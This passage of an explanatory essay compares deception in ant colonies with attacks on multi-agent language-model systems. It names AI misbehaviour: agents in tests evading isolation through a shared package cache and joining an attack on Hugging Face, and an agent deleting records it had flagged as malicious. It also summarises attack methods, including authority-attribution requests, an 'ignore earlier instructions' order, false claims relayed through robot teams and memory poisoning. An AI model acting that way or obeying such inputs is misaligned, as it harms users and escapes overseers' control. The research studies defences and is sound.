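All the groups produced a steady beat, but only the ants and the caterpillars with the closest ties to them also had a significant excess of ratios near 1/3 and 2/3. This boundary may be less sharp than it seems, because caterpillars with weak ties to ants narrowly missed significance at one of the two values (*p* = 0.07). Even the closely associated caterpillars did not fully match the ants, as they paused longer between bursts and kept a steadier beat.

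We don't yet know whether this rhythm is part of the deception. The closely associated group contained eight caterpillars from two species, and only *M. alcon* lives entirely as a parasite. The rhythm may therefore help caterpillars that cooperate with ants as much as those that exploit them. De Gregorio and colleagues worked from recordings and did not test whether ants respond to the rhythm.

### Imitating several castes, or a whole brood

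The beetle *Paussus favieri* lives in nests of the ant *Pheidole pallidula*, where it eats adult ants and brood without provoking an attack. Di Giulio and colleagues recorded nine beetles from the High Atlas in Morocco, and each made three types of pulse. The beetle alternates pulses that resemble the sounds of soldiers and workers with pulses that resemble the sounds of workers alone. In separate bursts, it makes pulses closer to the queen's. The ridges that produce the sound are on the beetle's hind legs and are much more widely spaced than those on an ant's abdomen, so quite different anatomy can produce a similar sound.

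The researchers played these sounds to pairs of workers from ten colonies, and the observer did not know which recording was playing. The ants responded to the beetle's sounds, but not to all of them in the same way. Di Giulio and colleagues infer that the queen-like pulses lead ants to treat the beetle as royalty. This goes somewhat beyond the playbacks, which measured behaviour such as approaching, touching and guarding a speaker. Live beetles also give off chemicals that appease ants. The playbacks also combined the two alternating pulses in one recording, so they tested two of the beetle's signals, not all three.

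A parasite can also exaggerate a signal. A young common cuckoo pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, then needs about as much food as the whole brood would have eaten. Its begging call is so rapid that it sounds like several hungry chicks. In the 1990s Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced cuckoos in reed warbler nests with single blackbird or song thrush chicks of similar size. The warblers brought these chicks less food than they brought a cuckoo, but brought as much when the researchers played cuckoo calls beside the nest. Begging signals need rather than rank, but even though the parents could see only one open mouth, they worked harder when they heard what sounded like a brood.

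### A genuine member as the source of a false signal

Caterpillars, beetles and cuckoos deceive their hosts as outsiders, but the tapeworm *Anomotaenia brevis* makes genuine members of a *Temnothorax nylanderi* ant colony give off the false signal. Ant larvae pick up the tapeworm when they eat woodpecker droppings, and it has to get back into a woodpecker to breed. Irving (2026) describes the effects on infected workers in *A Wild Parasite Makes Ants Live Longer*. They are paler and smaller than their nestmates and smell different, and other ants seem to take their smell for a queen's. Nestmates feed, groom and carry them at the expense of the rest of the colony. Infected workers do little work and can live up to ten times as long as they otherwise would. They stay where they are when a woodpecker breaks into the nest, while healthy ants scatter.

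Biologists from Mainz and Zhejiang reported in July 2026 on gene activity in tapeworm-infected ant workers, healthy workers and queens. In the fat body, a tissue involved in metabolism and immunity, infected workers resembled queens much more than healthy workers did. Their brains did not show this resemblance to queens. The signalling molecules in infected brains differed from those the tapeworm makes, which suggests that the parasite works by altering the ant's own regulation.

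Gene activity cannot show which signal the nestmates respond to, so the queen-like smell is the likely but unproven explanation. Whatever the signal is, checking where these workers came from would not protect the colony, because they hatched in the nest.

### Requests that cite an authority

The simplest way to claim rank among agents is to say that someone important wants a thing done. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims on groups of agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each group had four agents with different jobs and tools. The attack was a harmful request with an added phrase attributing it to an authority, such as an administrator. It counted as successful if an agent used a tool to carry out the harmful action.

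They tested each of ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 of these requests in each of three main arrangements. A central coordinator assigned the work, the agents took turns in a fixed order, or each agent chose which would go next (a "swarm"). On average, the requests succeeded 78% of the time with a coordinator, 80% with fixed turns and 82% in the swarm. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 98%.

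Kavathekar and colleagues conclude that agents give priority to instructions from perceived authorities. Their results only partly support this, because they do not report how often the same requests succeeded without the false attribution. The nearest comparison is another attack in the same tests, a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions and do something harmful. Averaged over the ten models, this order succeeded 82% of the time with a coordinator, 79% with fixed turns and 68% in the swarm. Citing an authority was therefore clearly more effective than the blunt order only in the swarm.

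Some of the obedience may have had little to do with rank. One agent identified an order to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, then deleted them anyway. The false attribution was also part of the user's request, and agents are built to follow users' requests.

In a further test, a hostile agent tried to influence its teammates by persuasion alone and failed with every model in every arrangement. This fits the idea that agents respond more to who seems to be asking than to the quality of the argument, but the persuader was a fellow agent and not the user, so the two tests differ in more than their wording. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have resisted false identities better in other tests.

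### Unsafe claims in the form that robots expect

An attacker may not need to mention authority at all if the group already trusts a certain kind of message. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, studied this in simulated teams of four-legged robots, some of which worked with drones. A language model controlled each robot. The researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, and they compared three architectures, meaning ways of organising communication:

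- In a peer system, the robots decide what to do by sending messages to one another.
- In a system with an initial central plan, a central model proposes a plan and the robots work out the rest among themselves.
- In a system with planner feedback, the robots report to a central planner, which revises the plan and assigns each robot its actions.

The peer teams had three tasks: patrolling a warehouse within assigned zones, working in a hospital without misusing their cameras, and escorting hazardous cargo in formation. The teams with a central planner had two others: patrolling a warehouse with both ground robots and drones, and inspecting items and matching them to suitable carriers before handing them over.

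The outside attacker could talk to only one robot, in ordinary language. Because a robot may well refuse an unsafe order directly from an outsider, the attacker asked it to pass on an unsupported claim about the state of the work, such as that a zone was clear. In the peer system, the robot sent this claim to a teammate as a normal message. Where there was an initial plan, the message appeared to refine that plan. Where the planner took feedback, the planner received the claim as a robot's report. The receiver saw a colleague's update in the usual format, with no sign that it had come from an outsider.

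The attack thus had to suit the system, much as a *Maculinea* caterpillar has to suit its host. But the caterpillar's mimicry took generations to evolve and fails in the nest of the wrong species, whereas an attacker can immediately rewrite a claim for a different system. In this study, the attacker needed to know only roughly how the team communicated.

Huang and colleagues count a claim as endorsed if the contacted robot passes it on as its own message and at least one other robot accepts, repeats or acts on it.

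| Architecture | Form of the outside claim | Endorsed, with safety rules | Endorsed, without safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | Message to a teammate | 92.9% | 96.7% |
| Initial central plan | Refinement of the plan | 45.5% | 59.1% |
| Planner feedback | Report to the planner | 30.4% | 34.1% |

Among peers, every endorsed claim led to what the researchers call activation, with or without safety rules in the robots' instructions. They counted a claim as activated if a follow-up message caused an unsafe action, got round a constraint or spread the claim further, so some endorsed claims may not have led to an unsafe action.

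The highest figures that Huang and colleagues highlight for the centrally planned teams use a different measure, the share of possible violations that the attack produced. For each task, the researchers listed the possible violations, such as a particular robot leaving its zone. With an initial central plan, the attack produced 97.8% of them (44 of 45 over repeated runs) in the patrol with drones, using GPT-3.5-Turbo or Qwen3, even though the robots had safety rules. With planner feedback, it produced 88.3% (53 of 60) in the item-matching task, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and no safety rules.

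These results are for particular models and tasks, and they can change a great deal with the conditions. In the item-matching task, GPT-3.5-Turbo committed 53 of 60 violations without safety rules and 23 with them. GPT-4o committed only 4 without them.

Peer teams endorsed far more claims than the other teams, but they did different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. On the tasks that the two centrally planned systems shared, the planner that stayed involved endorsed fewer claims than the one that only made an initial plan. Requiring evidence also seems to have helped. In the item-matching task, where robots have to inspect things before a handover, teams with an initial plan endorsed only 31% to 38% of claims.

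Safety rules made individual robots much better at recognising unsafe requests, raising their average security score from 65.5 to 91.4. The rules were much less protective when the claim came from a teammate. In the peer patrol, robots running Qwen3 with safety rules still committed an average of 5.6 of the six possible violations.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who already controlled one of the robots, which is the closest counterpart to the infected ants. This attacker did not have to persuade a robot to pass on the claim. Inside attacks were stronger on average, but not in every case. In the drone patrol with an initial plan, GPT-4o teams with safety rules committed 6.2 of nine possible violations under the outside attack and none under the inside one, so at least in that case, an uncompromised robot repeating a false claim did more damage than a robot the attacker controlled.

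### Checking the evidence behind a claim

The ants and robots in these cases are fooled because they treat a signal that normally comes with authority as proof of authority. Normally, only queens make queen sounds, and a robot reports a zone clear because it has looked. An imitator needs to copy only the signal. Verifying the sender's identity would not have stopped the outside attack on the robots, because a genuine team member sent the false report.

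The comparison is weaker for remedies, because a robot's report usually concerns something another robot can inspect, whereas a queen's sound contains no claim that a worker could check. Huang and colleagues used this difference in their Claim Provenance and Verification Gate, a program that examines each message before the receiving robot or planner uses it. The gate looks for supporting evidence, such as an inspection result or a verified record from the planner, and classes the claim as verified, unverified, contradictory or in need of a local check. It passes on verified messages unchanged and adds a warning to all the others that the claim is not conclusive evidence of, for example, a completed job or an approved action.

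The researchers tested the gate with Qwen3, using safety rules and one task for each architecture, against both outside and inside attackers. Averaged over the six combinations of architecture and attacker, the violation rate fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. The number of distinct violations over three runs of each combination fell from 81 to 45. The largest and smallest drops in the violation rate were both in the drone patrol, where it fell from 87.5% to 37.5% against the outside attacker and from 66.7% to 54.2% against the inside attacker.

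Huang and colleagues did not test why over a third remained, but a likely reason is that the gate warns without blocking, so the receiving model still reads the false claim and can act on it. In the drone patrol with an inside attacker, the gate flagged 105 of 144 messages for a local check but could not make a robot carry one out. A gate that held back every unverified message would probably prevent more violations, but it would also delay true reports that nobody had yet confirmed. The trial covered only attacks, so it did not measure how many true reports would be delayed.

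## False entries in shared trails and records

A robot that receives a false report at least knows which teammate sent it, but an ant that crosses a scent trail cannot tell who laid it or why. AI agents coordinate in a similar way through shared documents, code repositories or task queues, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as forms of stigmergy. An adversary who can write to one of these can mislead agents without sending them a message.

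### The feedback loop in a trail

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959, from the Greek for "sign" and "work", to explain how termites build complex nests without a plan. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) describes how a termite drops a mud pellet laced with pheromone, which prompts a neighbour to drop another nearby. Ant trails build up in a similar way, as ants that follow a trail and find food add more scent. The scent evaporates, so the trail fades unless ants keep renewing it.

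*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reduces the loop to one line for a virtual pheromone. The strength *ρ* of the mark at a given place changes at each step according to

*ρ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *α*)*ρ*(*t*) + *β*,

where *α* is the fraction that evaporates and *β* is the amount that agents add. Under steady use, the strength settles at *β*/*α*, because evaporation then removes exactly as much as the agents add. If *α* is 0.1 and every agent abandons the trail, it loses half its strength in about seven steps.

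Because the formula does not include who made each deposit, ten deposits by one agent strengthen the mark as much as one deposit by each of ten agents. A follower therefore cannot tell a popular trail from one that a single saboteur marked repeatedly. Until it evaporates, a single deposit can also steer every ant that passes.

### A simulated colony with saboteurs

Aswale and colleagues measured how few saboteurs it takes to disrupt a colony with false food trails. They simulated 1,024 ants for 50,000 steps and averaged 20 runs for each setting. Ants searching for food laid a "home" scent, and ants carrying food back laid a "food" scent. The strength of each new deposit was

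intensity = 1000 · exp(−*λτ*),

where *λ* is 0.01 and *τ* is the number of steps since the ant left the nest (for home scent) or found food (for food scent). A deposit therefore has a strength of 1,000 at the start and 368 when *τ* reaches 100. Once on the ground, the scent evaporated at a constant rate. Deposits did not add up, because each cell of the map kept only the stronger of the old and new values. Every seven steps, an ant sampled 32 random points around it and headed for the strongest scent it found, with some random error.

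Under these rules, saboteurs could win by keeping their scent fresh but not by piling it up. They started in the nest, facing the food, and after 100 steps began to lay food scent continuously without having found any. In the first version, this worked for about 10,000 steps and then weakened as *τ* grew. The researchers then reset a saboteur's *τ* to zero whenever it passed through the nest. The saboteurs gathered there and surrounded the nest with food scent at full strength, and most honest ants could not get out. The false scent was strongest near the nest, where a genuine food trail is weakest because the ants laying it have walked all the way from the food.

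Without saboteurs, each ant collected an average of 21.74 units of food. The last column of the table gives the results with a warning scent as a defence.

| Saboteurs | Evaporation of false scent | Food per honest ant | Food per honest ant with warning scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ants (0.39%) | None | About 5% of normal | Not reported |
| 32 ants (3.13%) | Same as honest scent | 0.14 | Over 8 at best |
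| 128 ants (12.5%) | Five times faster | 0.12 | Almost 8 at best |
| 512 ants (50%) | None | 0.02 | 0.35 |

With 32 saboteurs, only 13.1% of the honest ants ever delivered food, and that figure stopped rising a fifth of the way through the run. Most of the ants that delivered food became trapped when they returned to the nest. They got home easily because the saboteurs did not interfere with the home scent.

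The saboteurs' scent was permanent, while the honest ants' scent still faded. The result with four saboteurs therefore measures the advantage of a false mark that outlasts the true ones. It does not predict what happens when no marks fade, as is usually the case in digital records. The saboteurs also had the advantage of facing the food from the start.

The published settings are also hard to reconcile. An ant walking straight from the food to the nest would need over 900 steps, by which time its new deposits would have almost no strength, yet a full-strength mark would take 62,500 steps to evaporate, longer than the whole run. The simulator may have counted time in different units from the paper. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern that fewer saboteurs are needed when their scent lasts longer.

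### A warning scent and its limits

The defence gives each honest ant a counter called "patience", *ρ*, which falls as the ant follows food scent without finding food. Searching ants lay a warning scent of strength 1000 · exp(−*λρ*). If patience starts at 250, the warning's strength rises from 82 to 1000 as patience runs out. Ants ignore any cell where the warning is stronger than the food scent. Patience returns to its maximum when an ant finds food, and it refills gradually where there is no food scent.

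At the best settings, with 32 saboteurs, over 96% of honest ants collected food at least once. The average was just over 8 units, almost 60 times as much as without the warning but less than 40% of what an undisturbed colony collected. When patience was very short or refilled slowly, ants distrusted genuine trails too, and collected only 1 to 5 units each. Very long patience also gave worse results, presumably because ants stayed on false trails for longer. The researchers tested the warning only in colonies under attack, so we don't know how much it would reduce food collection in a healthy one. They also didn't let the saboteurs lay warning scent over genuine trails, which would be an obvious next move.

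The defence failed against 512 saboteurs whose false scent was permanent. The honest ants' warning evaporated, so they could never build up enough of it to cancel the false scent. They ended up circling the nest, and few found food a second time.

Real ants may be capable of part of this defence. According to the title of a 2021 study by Wenig, Bach and Czaczkes, which Aswale and colleagues cite, ants can learn to ignore pheromone trails but not to avoid them. An ant that ignores a trail chooses its path as if the scent were absent, while one that avoids it goes elsewhere because of the scent. The simulated defence only requires ants to ignore trails. However, it relies on ants warning one another, while the 2021 study concerns what ants learn about trails.

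No later study of robot swarms seems to have answered this one directly. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) covers hostile robots in a swarm monitoring an area, and it reviews an earlier method for identifying robots that stop or move at the wrong speed or in the wrong direction. Such methods are meant to detect saboteurs rather than false marks. They might not help much here, because Aswale and colleagues made their saboteurs indistinguishable from honest ants.

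### How readily agents use unsigned entries

Groups of language-model agents often share a *blackboard*, which *Terrarium* (2025) defines as a structured workspace where agents post partial results, hypotheses and goals for others to refine or refute. The design is decades older than language models and first coordinated separate programs in systems such as HEARSAY-II.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents use entries that carry no author's name. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store, but told each agent that the store was its own workspace. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation and needed the other's result to finish, but nobody told them that other agents existed. The researchers ran the experiment with nine models, in two versions built independently. In 501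 runs, an agent saw another agent's entry in a listing of the store, and in 493 of these an agent read such an entry.

The researchers also placed the missing results in the store beforehand, with no author. All four models tested this way used them, and in the first version both agents reached the right answer in at least 48 of 50 runs with each model. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the four, had written nothing useful to the store in 100 earlier runs, so an agent may use entries in a store even if it adds no useful ones itself.

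The planted values were true, so this experiment measures reliance, not poisoning. But neither agent had the numbers it needed to check the other's half, so a plausible false value would probably have worked as well. In one run where an agent could check, it calculated 52 and saved it, but another agent then overwrote the entry with 77. The first agent read the 77, noted that it was incorrect and submitted 52.

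Agents' exposure to false entries also depends partly on how often they check the store. When the researchers removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in only 1 of 50 runs, down from all 50. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, likewise found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

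Large numbers of agents can come to act on entries in a shared store that nobody intended for communication. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI tests that were supposed to be isolated from one another found traces of other agents in a shared cache of software packages and turned the cache into a message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an independent investigation that counted about 1,200 agents on the board within a week, roughly 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents set up the board themselves, so this was not a hijack by an outsider.

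### Small numbers of false entries

Karunanidhi (2026) found in *Utility Under Attack* that plain false statements can do a lot of damage. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, and memory software made by Karunanidhi's own company. For each of 120 questions, Karunanidhi added three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer, such as 15 music playlists when the user had 20. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%.

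The software screened every entry before storing it, but refused none of the 360 false statements. In a separate test, the same screening caught 83% of hidden instructions. The false statements contained no instructions or suspicious wording, so a filter would have needed to know the right answers to recognise them.

The false entries had so much influence because Karunanidhi phrased them like the expected questions. An agent reads only the few memory entries that a search ranks as most relevant, so 1.2% of the memory can be a large part of what it reads. The simulated saboteurs similarly gained influence by concentrating scent at the nest, where every ant had to pass.

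Other attacks have used even fewer entries or less access. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the 2024 attack AgentPoison succeeded over 80% of the time on average with 0.1% of entries poisoned. Its entries were optimised so that the search would retrieve them. *SMSR* (2026) reports a success rate of about 98% for MINJA, an attack on shared memory by someone who only uses the assistant in the normal way, but that rate measures whether entries were planted, not whether they later caused harm. Yang and colleagues point out in their review that studies count different events as a successful attack, so these percentages cannot be ranked.

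In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a malicious instruction stored in an agent's memory would affect its later actions. They added the instruction to one tool result in the agent's first session, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work or workplace chat. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems on 93 sequences of tasks. Depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of sequences. After another model refined the instruction for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

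Four of the five systems stored the original instruction nearly every time, so most of the variation arose after storage. The search returned the poisoned instruction in 33% of later sessions with one system and 90% with another. When the agent retrieved the instruction, it followed it about a quarter of the time or less. These tests followed one agent through successive sessions, so they do not measure how poison spreads through a group.

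### When the deceived reinforce the false entry

In the simulated colony, honest ants laid food scent only after finding food, so ants misled by a false trail never strengthened it. Agents with a memory can strengthen a false entry even if following it brings no good result. An agent that follows a poisoned instruction may record what it did, and that record carries the instruction into later sessions.

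Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. In A-MEM, which stores linked notes, copies appeared in 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the malicious instruction, and in 63% for the refined version. The researchers suggest that several matching entries can make the instruction look like an established requirement. In this respect a poisoned memory is worse than a false trail, because the deceived agents write some of the false entries themselves.

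Copies also make a false entry harder to clean up, because deleting the original leaves them in place. Yang and colleagues note in their review that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention.

### Recording who wrote an entry

If each entry carries a reliable record of its source, an attacker can no longer turn one voice into many. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested this with a belief that four trusted observations supported and up to 50 false observations contradicted. Each observation had a reliability of

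*r* = min(source trust, content confidence),

so confident wording could lower an entry's weight but never raise it above the limit for its source. With the false observations limited to a trust of 0.2, even 50 of them never overturned the belief. Of the strategies tested, only this one resisted such a flood. The experiment assumed, however, that the system always knew the correct trust level for each source.

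A source record can also exclude true information. Karunanidhi's software ranked entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trust in their source. If the weights are *a* and *b*, a trusted true entry outranks an untrusted false one only when

*a*(*s*_false − *s*_true) < *b*(*p*_trusted − *p*_untrusted),

where *s* is similarity and *p* is source trust. At the default weights, trust could make up for a similarity gap of no more than 0.175, but the false entries had gained 0.32 by imitating the questions. The defence had no detectable effect.

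Giving more weight to trust raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% in a memory where most untrusted entries were harmless. But when the true answers came from untrusted sources, such as web pages or other agents, the search returned none of them and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works in both cases and instead proposes reserving a limited number of places in the search results by source, a design nobody has built yet.

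An agent that summarises a poisoned web page writes the summary under its own, trusted name. A source record therefore has to show where the information originated and every summary and copy it passed through, not just the last agent to write it down.

### Checking entries against other evidence

Agents can sometimes detect a false entry by comparing it with something else they know. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered an agent's working memory during tasks that had been going well. When they changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end because it had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict it. Later in a task, an agent can check its memory against the conversation history, unless it has discarded that history to save space. The study describes examples but gives no detection rates.

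A blackboard system can routinely compare entries with each other. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) assigns one agent to look for contradictions between messages and name the agents involved, who then discuss the contradiction. This can expose a false entry that conflicts with a true one, but not a false entry on a subject no other agent has written about.

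According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, checking individual agents is not enough when the shared memory itself is corrupted. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks each entry when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when a different agent reuses it. In one set of tests with a Gemma model, switching from checking only at retrieval to the full set of checks raised the rate of successful defence from 65.0% to 88.4%. The rate of damage from retrieved entries fell from 21.6% to 0.1%.

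Their system also updates an entry's usefulness after each task that draws on it:

new usefulness = 0.8 × old usefulness + 0.2 × *R*,

where *R* is 1 if the task succeeded and −1 if it failed. This has the same form as the virtual pheromone's rule, except that the result of the task takes the place of a new deposit. Four failures in a row take an entry from a usefulness of 1 to below zero. Like an ant's patience, the rule withdraws support from a mark that keeps leading nowhere.

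The comparison with ants fails on how success is judged. An ant succeeds by finding food, which a saboteur cannot fake. The full version of MAPLE-Guard used the benchmark's answer key to judge whether each task had succeeded, but groups of agents doing real work seldom have an answer key. The rule also gives equal credit to every entry used in a successful task, so a false entry can gain standing from tasks it didn't affect.

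### Evaporation and expiry

Digital records do not fade by themselves. *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (2026) treats a persistent digital medium as the special case in which the decay rule changes nothing. Similarly, Paredes García writes that in blockchain ledgers, which some engineers use to coordinate robot swarms, an outdated entry stays active unless a programmer has included an expiry rule.

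Expiry and evaporation both limit how long a false entry can work. If entries expire after time *T*, one false entry can mislead readers for at most *T*. An attacker who still has access needs to rewrite it only once every *T* to keep it active, much as the simulated saboteurs renewed their scent by passing through the nest. A shorter *T* makes the attacker write more often, but it also deletes more true entries before anyone needs them.

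That loss is usually smaller for ants. A food trail becomes false when the food runs out, so a colony gains by forgetting it. But a record of a user's allergy or the reason for a design decision may stay true for years and matter only once. A fixed expiry time would delete that record, while an attacker could keep renewing a false one. Agents could renew entries whenever they read them, but a widely read false entry would then never expire. Renewing an entry only after independent confirmation would be safer, although agents would again have to do the work of checking.

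Some indirect evidence suggests that false entries lose influence as a memory fills up. When Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the agent about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, the false entries affected at most 5.3% of later tasks in any memory system, because they had to compete with more entries in the search. Even so, with one system, Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of sequences. In longer sequences without the added conversations, the effect declined over time in four systems but stayed at about 15% of tasks in Letta, which shows the agent a core part of its memory in every session.

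This was dilution, and the experiment did not test expiry after a fixed time. A time limit would also have to account for copying. If entries expire after 30 days and an agent copies a false one on day 29, the copy lasts another 30 days unless it keeps the original's date.

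## False alarms and accusations against genuine members

In Aswale and colleagues' simulation, ants used a warning scent to defend against false trails, and the saboteurs never used that scent. Some real parasites do exploit their hosts' warnings, which can make a colony flee when there is no threat or attack its own members. Groups of AI agents become vulnerable to the same abuse once they can report, isolate or expel a suspect, because an adversary may be able to use these powers against honest agents.

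### Workers that kill their own queen

Some *Lasius* ant queens start a colony by taking over another species' nest, which works only if the resident queen dies. *Polyergus* queens kill the resident queen themselves. Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025) describes how *Lasius orientalis* and *Lasius umbratus* queens instead provoke the resident queen's own daughters into killing her. Taku Shimada and Yuji Tanaka, two ant keepers in Tokyo, observed this in captive colonies, and Keizo Takasuka, an ecologist at the university, helped them publish the observations in *Current Biology* in November 2025.

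Shimada kept an *L. orientalis* queen overnight with workers and cocoons of the host species, *Lasius flavus*, so that she picked up the colony's scent. *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother* (Tomma, 2025) reports that the parasite entered the nest the next day and that some workers even fed her. Hours later the parasite reached the resident queen and sprayed her with abdominal fluid, and the workers began to attack their mother. As the parasite sprayed about 15 times over 20 hours, the attacks grew more violent. After four days the workers had killed the queen and torn her body in half. The parasite began laying eggs about ten days later, and after about a year all of the colony's 3,000 or so workers were her offspring.

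In Tanaka's colony of *Lasius japonicus*, the *L. umbratus* queen sprayed only twice. The workers killed their mother within half a day, according to Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*.

These timings come from only one colony for each parasite species, according to Weisberger's *Scientists uncover an ant assassination scheme*, so the gap between half a day and four days could reflect the species, the colony or the individual queen. The behaviour itself is unlikely to be peculiar to one captive nest. In an interview in Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius*, Takasuka says that parasitism evolved separately in the two species and that Shimada also saw workers kill their queen after an *L. umbratus* intrusion about 20 years ago.

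The fluid is probably formic acid, which many ants spray in defence, but the team did not identify it chemically. Takasuka and Tomma also explain its effect differently. Takasuka thinks the workers recognise the acid as a danger signal and treat their drenched mother as the danger. In Tomma's account, the fluid changes the queen's usual odour, so the workers take her for a stranger. Spraying a queen with synthetic formic acid would show whether the acid alone is enough. Covering her odour with something harmless would help distinguish the two explanations.

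Under either explanation, the workers respond to the mark on the victim, not to whoever put it there. The alpha female of *Dinoponera quadriceps* uses a similar response when she dabs a mark on a challenger and her nestmates hold the challenger down. If colony members can mark an offender for punishment, an intruder could imitate the mark.

### Scattered defenders and stolen food

Slave-making ants use chemicals against whole groups of defenders. In 1971 Fred Regnier and Edward O. Wilson reported that workers of *Formica subintegra* carry large amounts of three acetates in an enlarged gland and spray them during raids. The acetates attract other raiders but make the defenders scatter, and Regnier and Wilson called them "propaganda substances". In the 1980s Allies, Bourke and Franks found that secretions of another slave-maker, *Harpagoxenus sublaevis*, make host workers attack one another,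 which is closer than scattering to what happens in the *Lasius* nests.

The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa, uses false alarms to steal food. In the Kalahari, Tom Flower and colleagues watched drongos follow foraging meerkats and pied babblers. The drongos gave genuine alarms when a predator approached, but they also called when there was none and took the food that the fleeing animals dropped. Stolen food made up almost a quarter of the drongos' diet.

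Drongos can copy the alarm calls of many other species. In playback experiments, babblers responded less when they heard the same alarm repeatedly, but they kept responding if the type of call changed. Wild drongos often switched calls when they tried to rob the same animal again, especially after a failure, and switching made success more likely.

It can make sense for an animal to keep fleeing even if many alarms are false. Suppose that a fraction *h* of alarms are genuine, that ignoring a genuine one does an average harm of *D* to the animal, and that fleeing does a harm of *F*. Fleeing is worthwhile when *hD* > *F*. If *D* is a thousand times *F*, the animal should flee as long as more than one alarm in a thousand is genuine. The drongo's genuine alarms help to keep *h* high enough.

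### Alarms that stop a group of agents

An attacker can exploit the same calculation when agents stop work at any warning of serious harm. The more serious the possible harm, the more false alarms the group should tolerate, and the group pauses for each one. Software can send alarms far faster than a drongo can call, so the pauses could leave little time for work.

There is little direct evidence of such attacks. Yang and colleagues' review cites one clear demonstration, an attack called CORBA in which blocking behaviour spreads from agent to agent. The review also suggests that attackers can target a group's defences. In the trial of a fake "leaked" key described earlier, the gateway cut off a legitimate agent that tried the key. An attacker might therefore get honest agents removed by persuading them to try such a key, although nobody in that trial attempted this.

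Unlike a meerkat, which may not get away if it pauses to look for the hawk, an agent can often check a log or take a second reading before it stops, provided that the delay is safe.

### How agents blame one another

An attacker may be able to get an honest agent blamed with little effort, because language models can be poor at assigning blame. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested agents working in a chain where a document could go missing at any link. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link in 95% of cases, almost regardless of where the fault had entered or which document was missing. Agents could decline to name an origin, but did so in fewer than 1% of the cases they escalated. An attacker further down such a chain could therefore expect the first agent to be blamed. Claude's accusations were considerably more informative, so the weakness depends on the model.

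*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) found a similar readiness to accuse in judges built on language models. In simulated robot accidents that nobody had caused, the judges named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

Agents may also accept blame they don't deserve. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work after a false accusation. In its tests, a user blames the agent's work for a new fault, and the evidence that would clear the agent is in a remote system it cannot reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. If it accepts the blame instead, it may damage working parts by trying to fix them, so the accuser can cause harm without convincing anyone else.

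Suspicion can be harmful even when nobody makes a deliberate false accusation. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four Gemini 3.1 Pro agents play chess as a team against an engine. On each turn the agents analysed four possible moves, discussed them and voted. In some games the researchers warned the agents that one of them might be an impostor. The table gives the median final advantage in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) over 20 games for each setting.

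| Team | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest player | +91 | +64 |
| One impostor, early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| One impostor, more evolved strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

Warning the team about an impostor left it about one and a half pawns worse off even when there was none. Honest agents accused one another, and some concluded that they must be the impostor themselves. When one agent was weak but honest, the others treated it as the impostor.

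The warning did help when there was an impostor, so its value depends on how often impostors appear. Treating the medians as averages gives a rough break-even point. Against the more evolved impostor, the warning gains 429.5 centipawns, and without one it loses 151.5. If a fraction *q* of games contain an impostor, the warning is worthwhile when

429.5*q* > 151.5(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 26%. For the early impostor, the figure is about 45%. Most groups of agents presumably contain impostors much less often than that.

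Clearing the agents of suspicion also had side effects. In some games a detector, a small language model that took no part in the discussion, showed each agent the probability that each teammate was an impostor. With four honest agents, these probabilities were nearly always zero. Some agents took this as proof that their teammates were competent, and a few took a zero to mean that the teammate was guilty. Agents who had correctly defended the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time after seeing the probabilities, compared with 31% without them.

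### One false promise in a stag hunt

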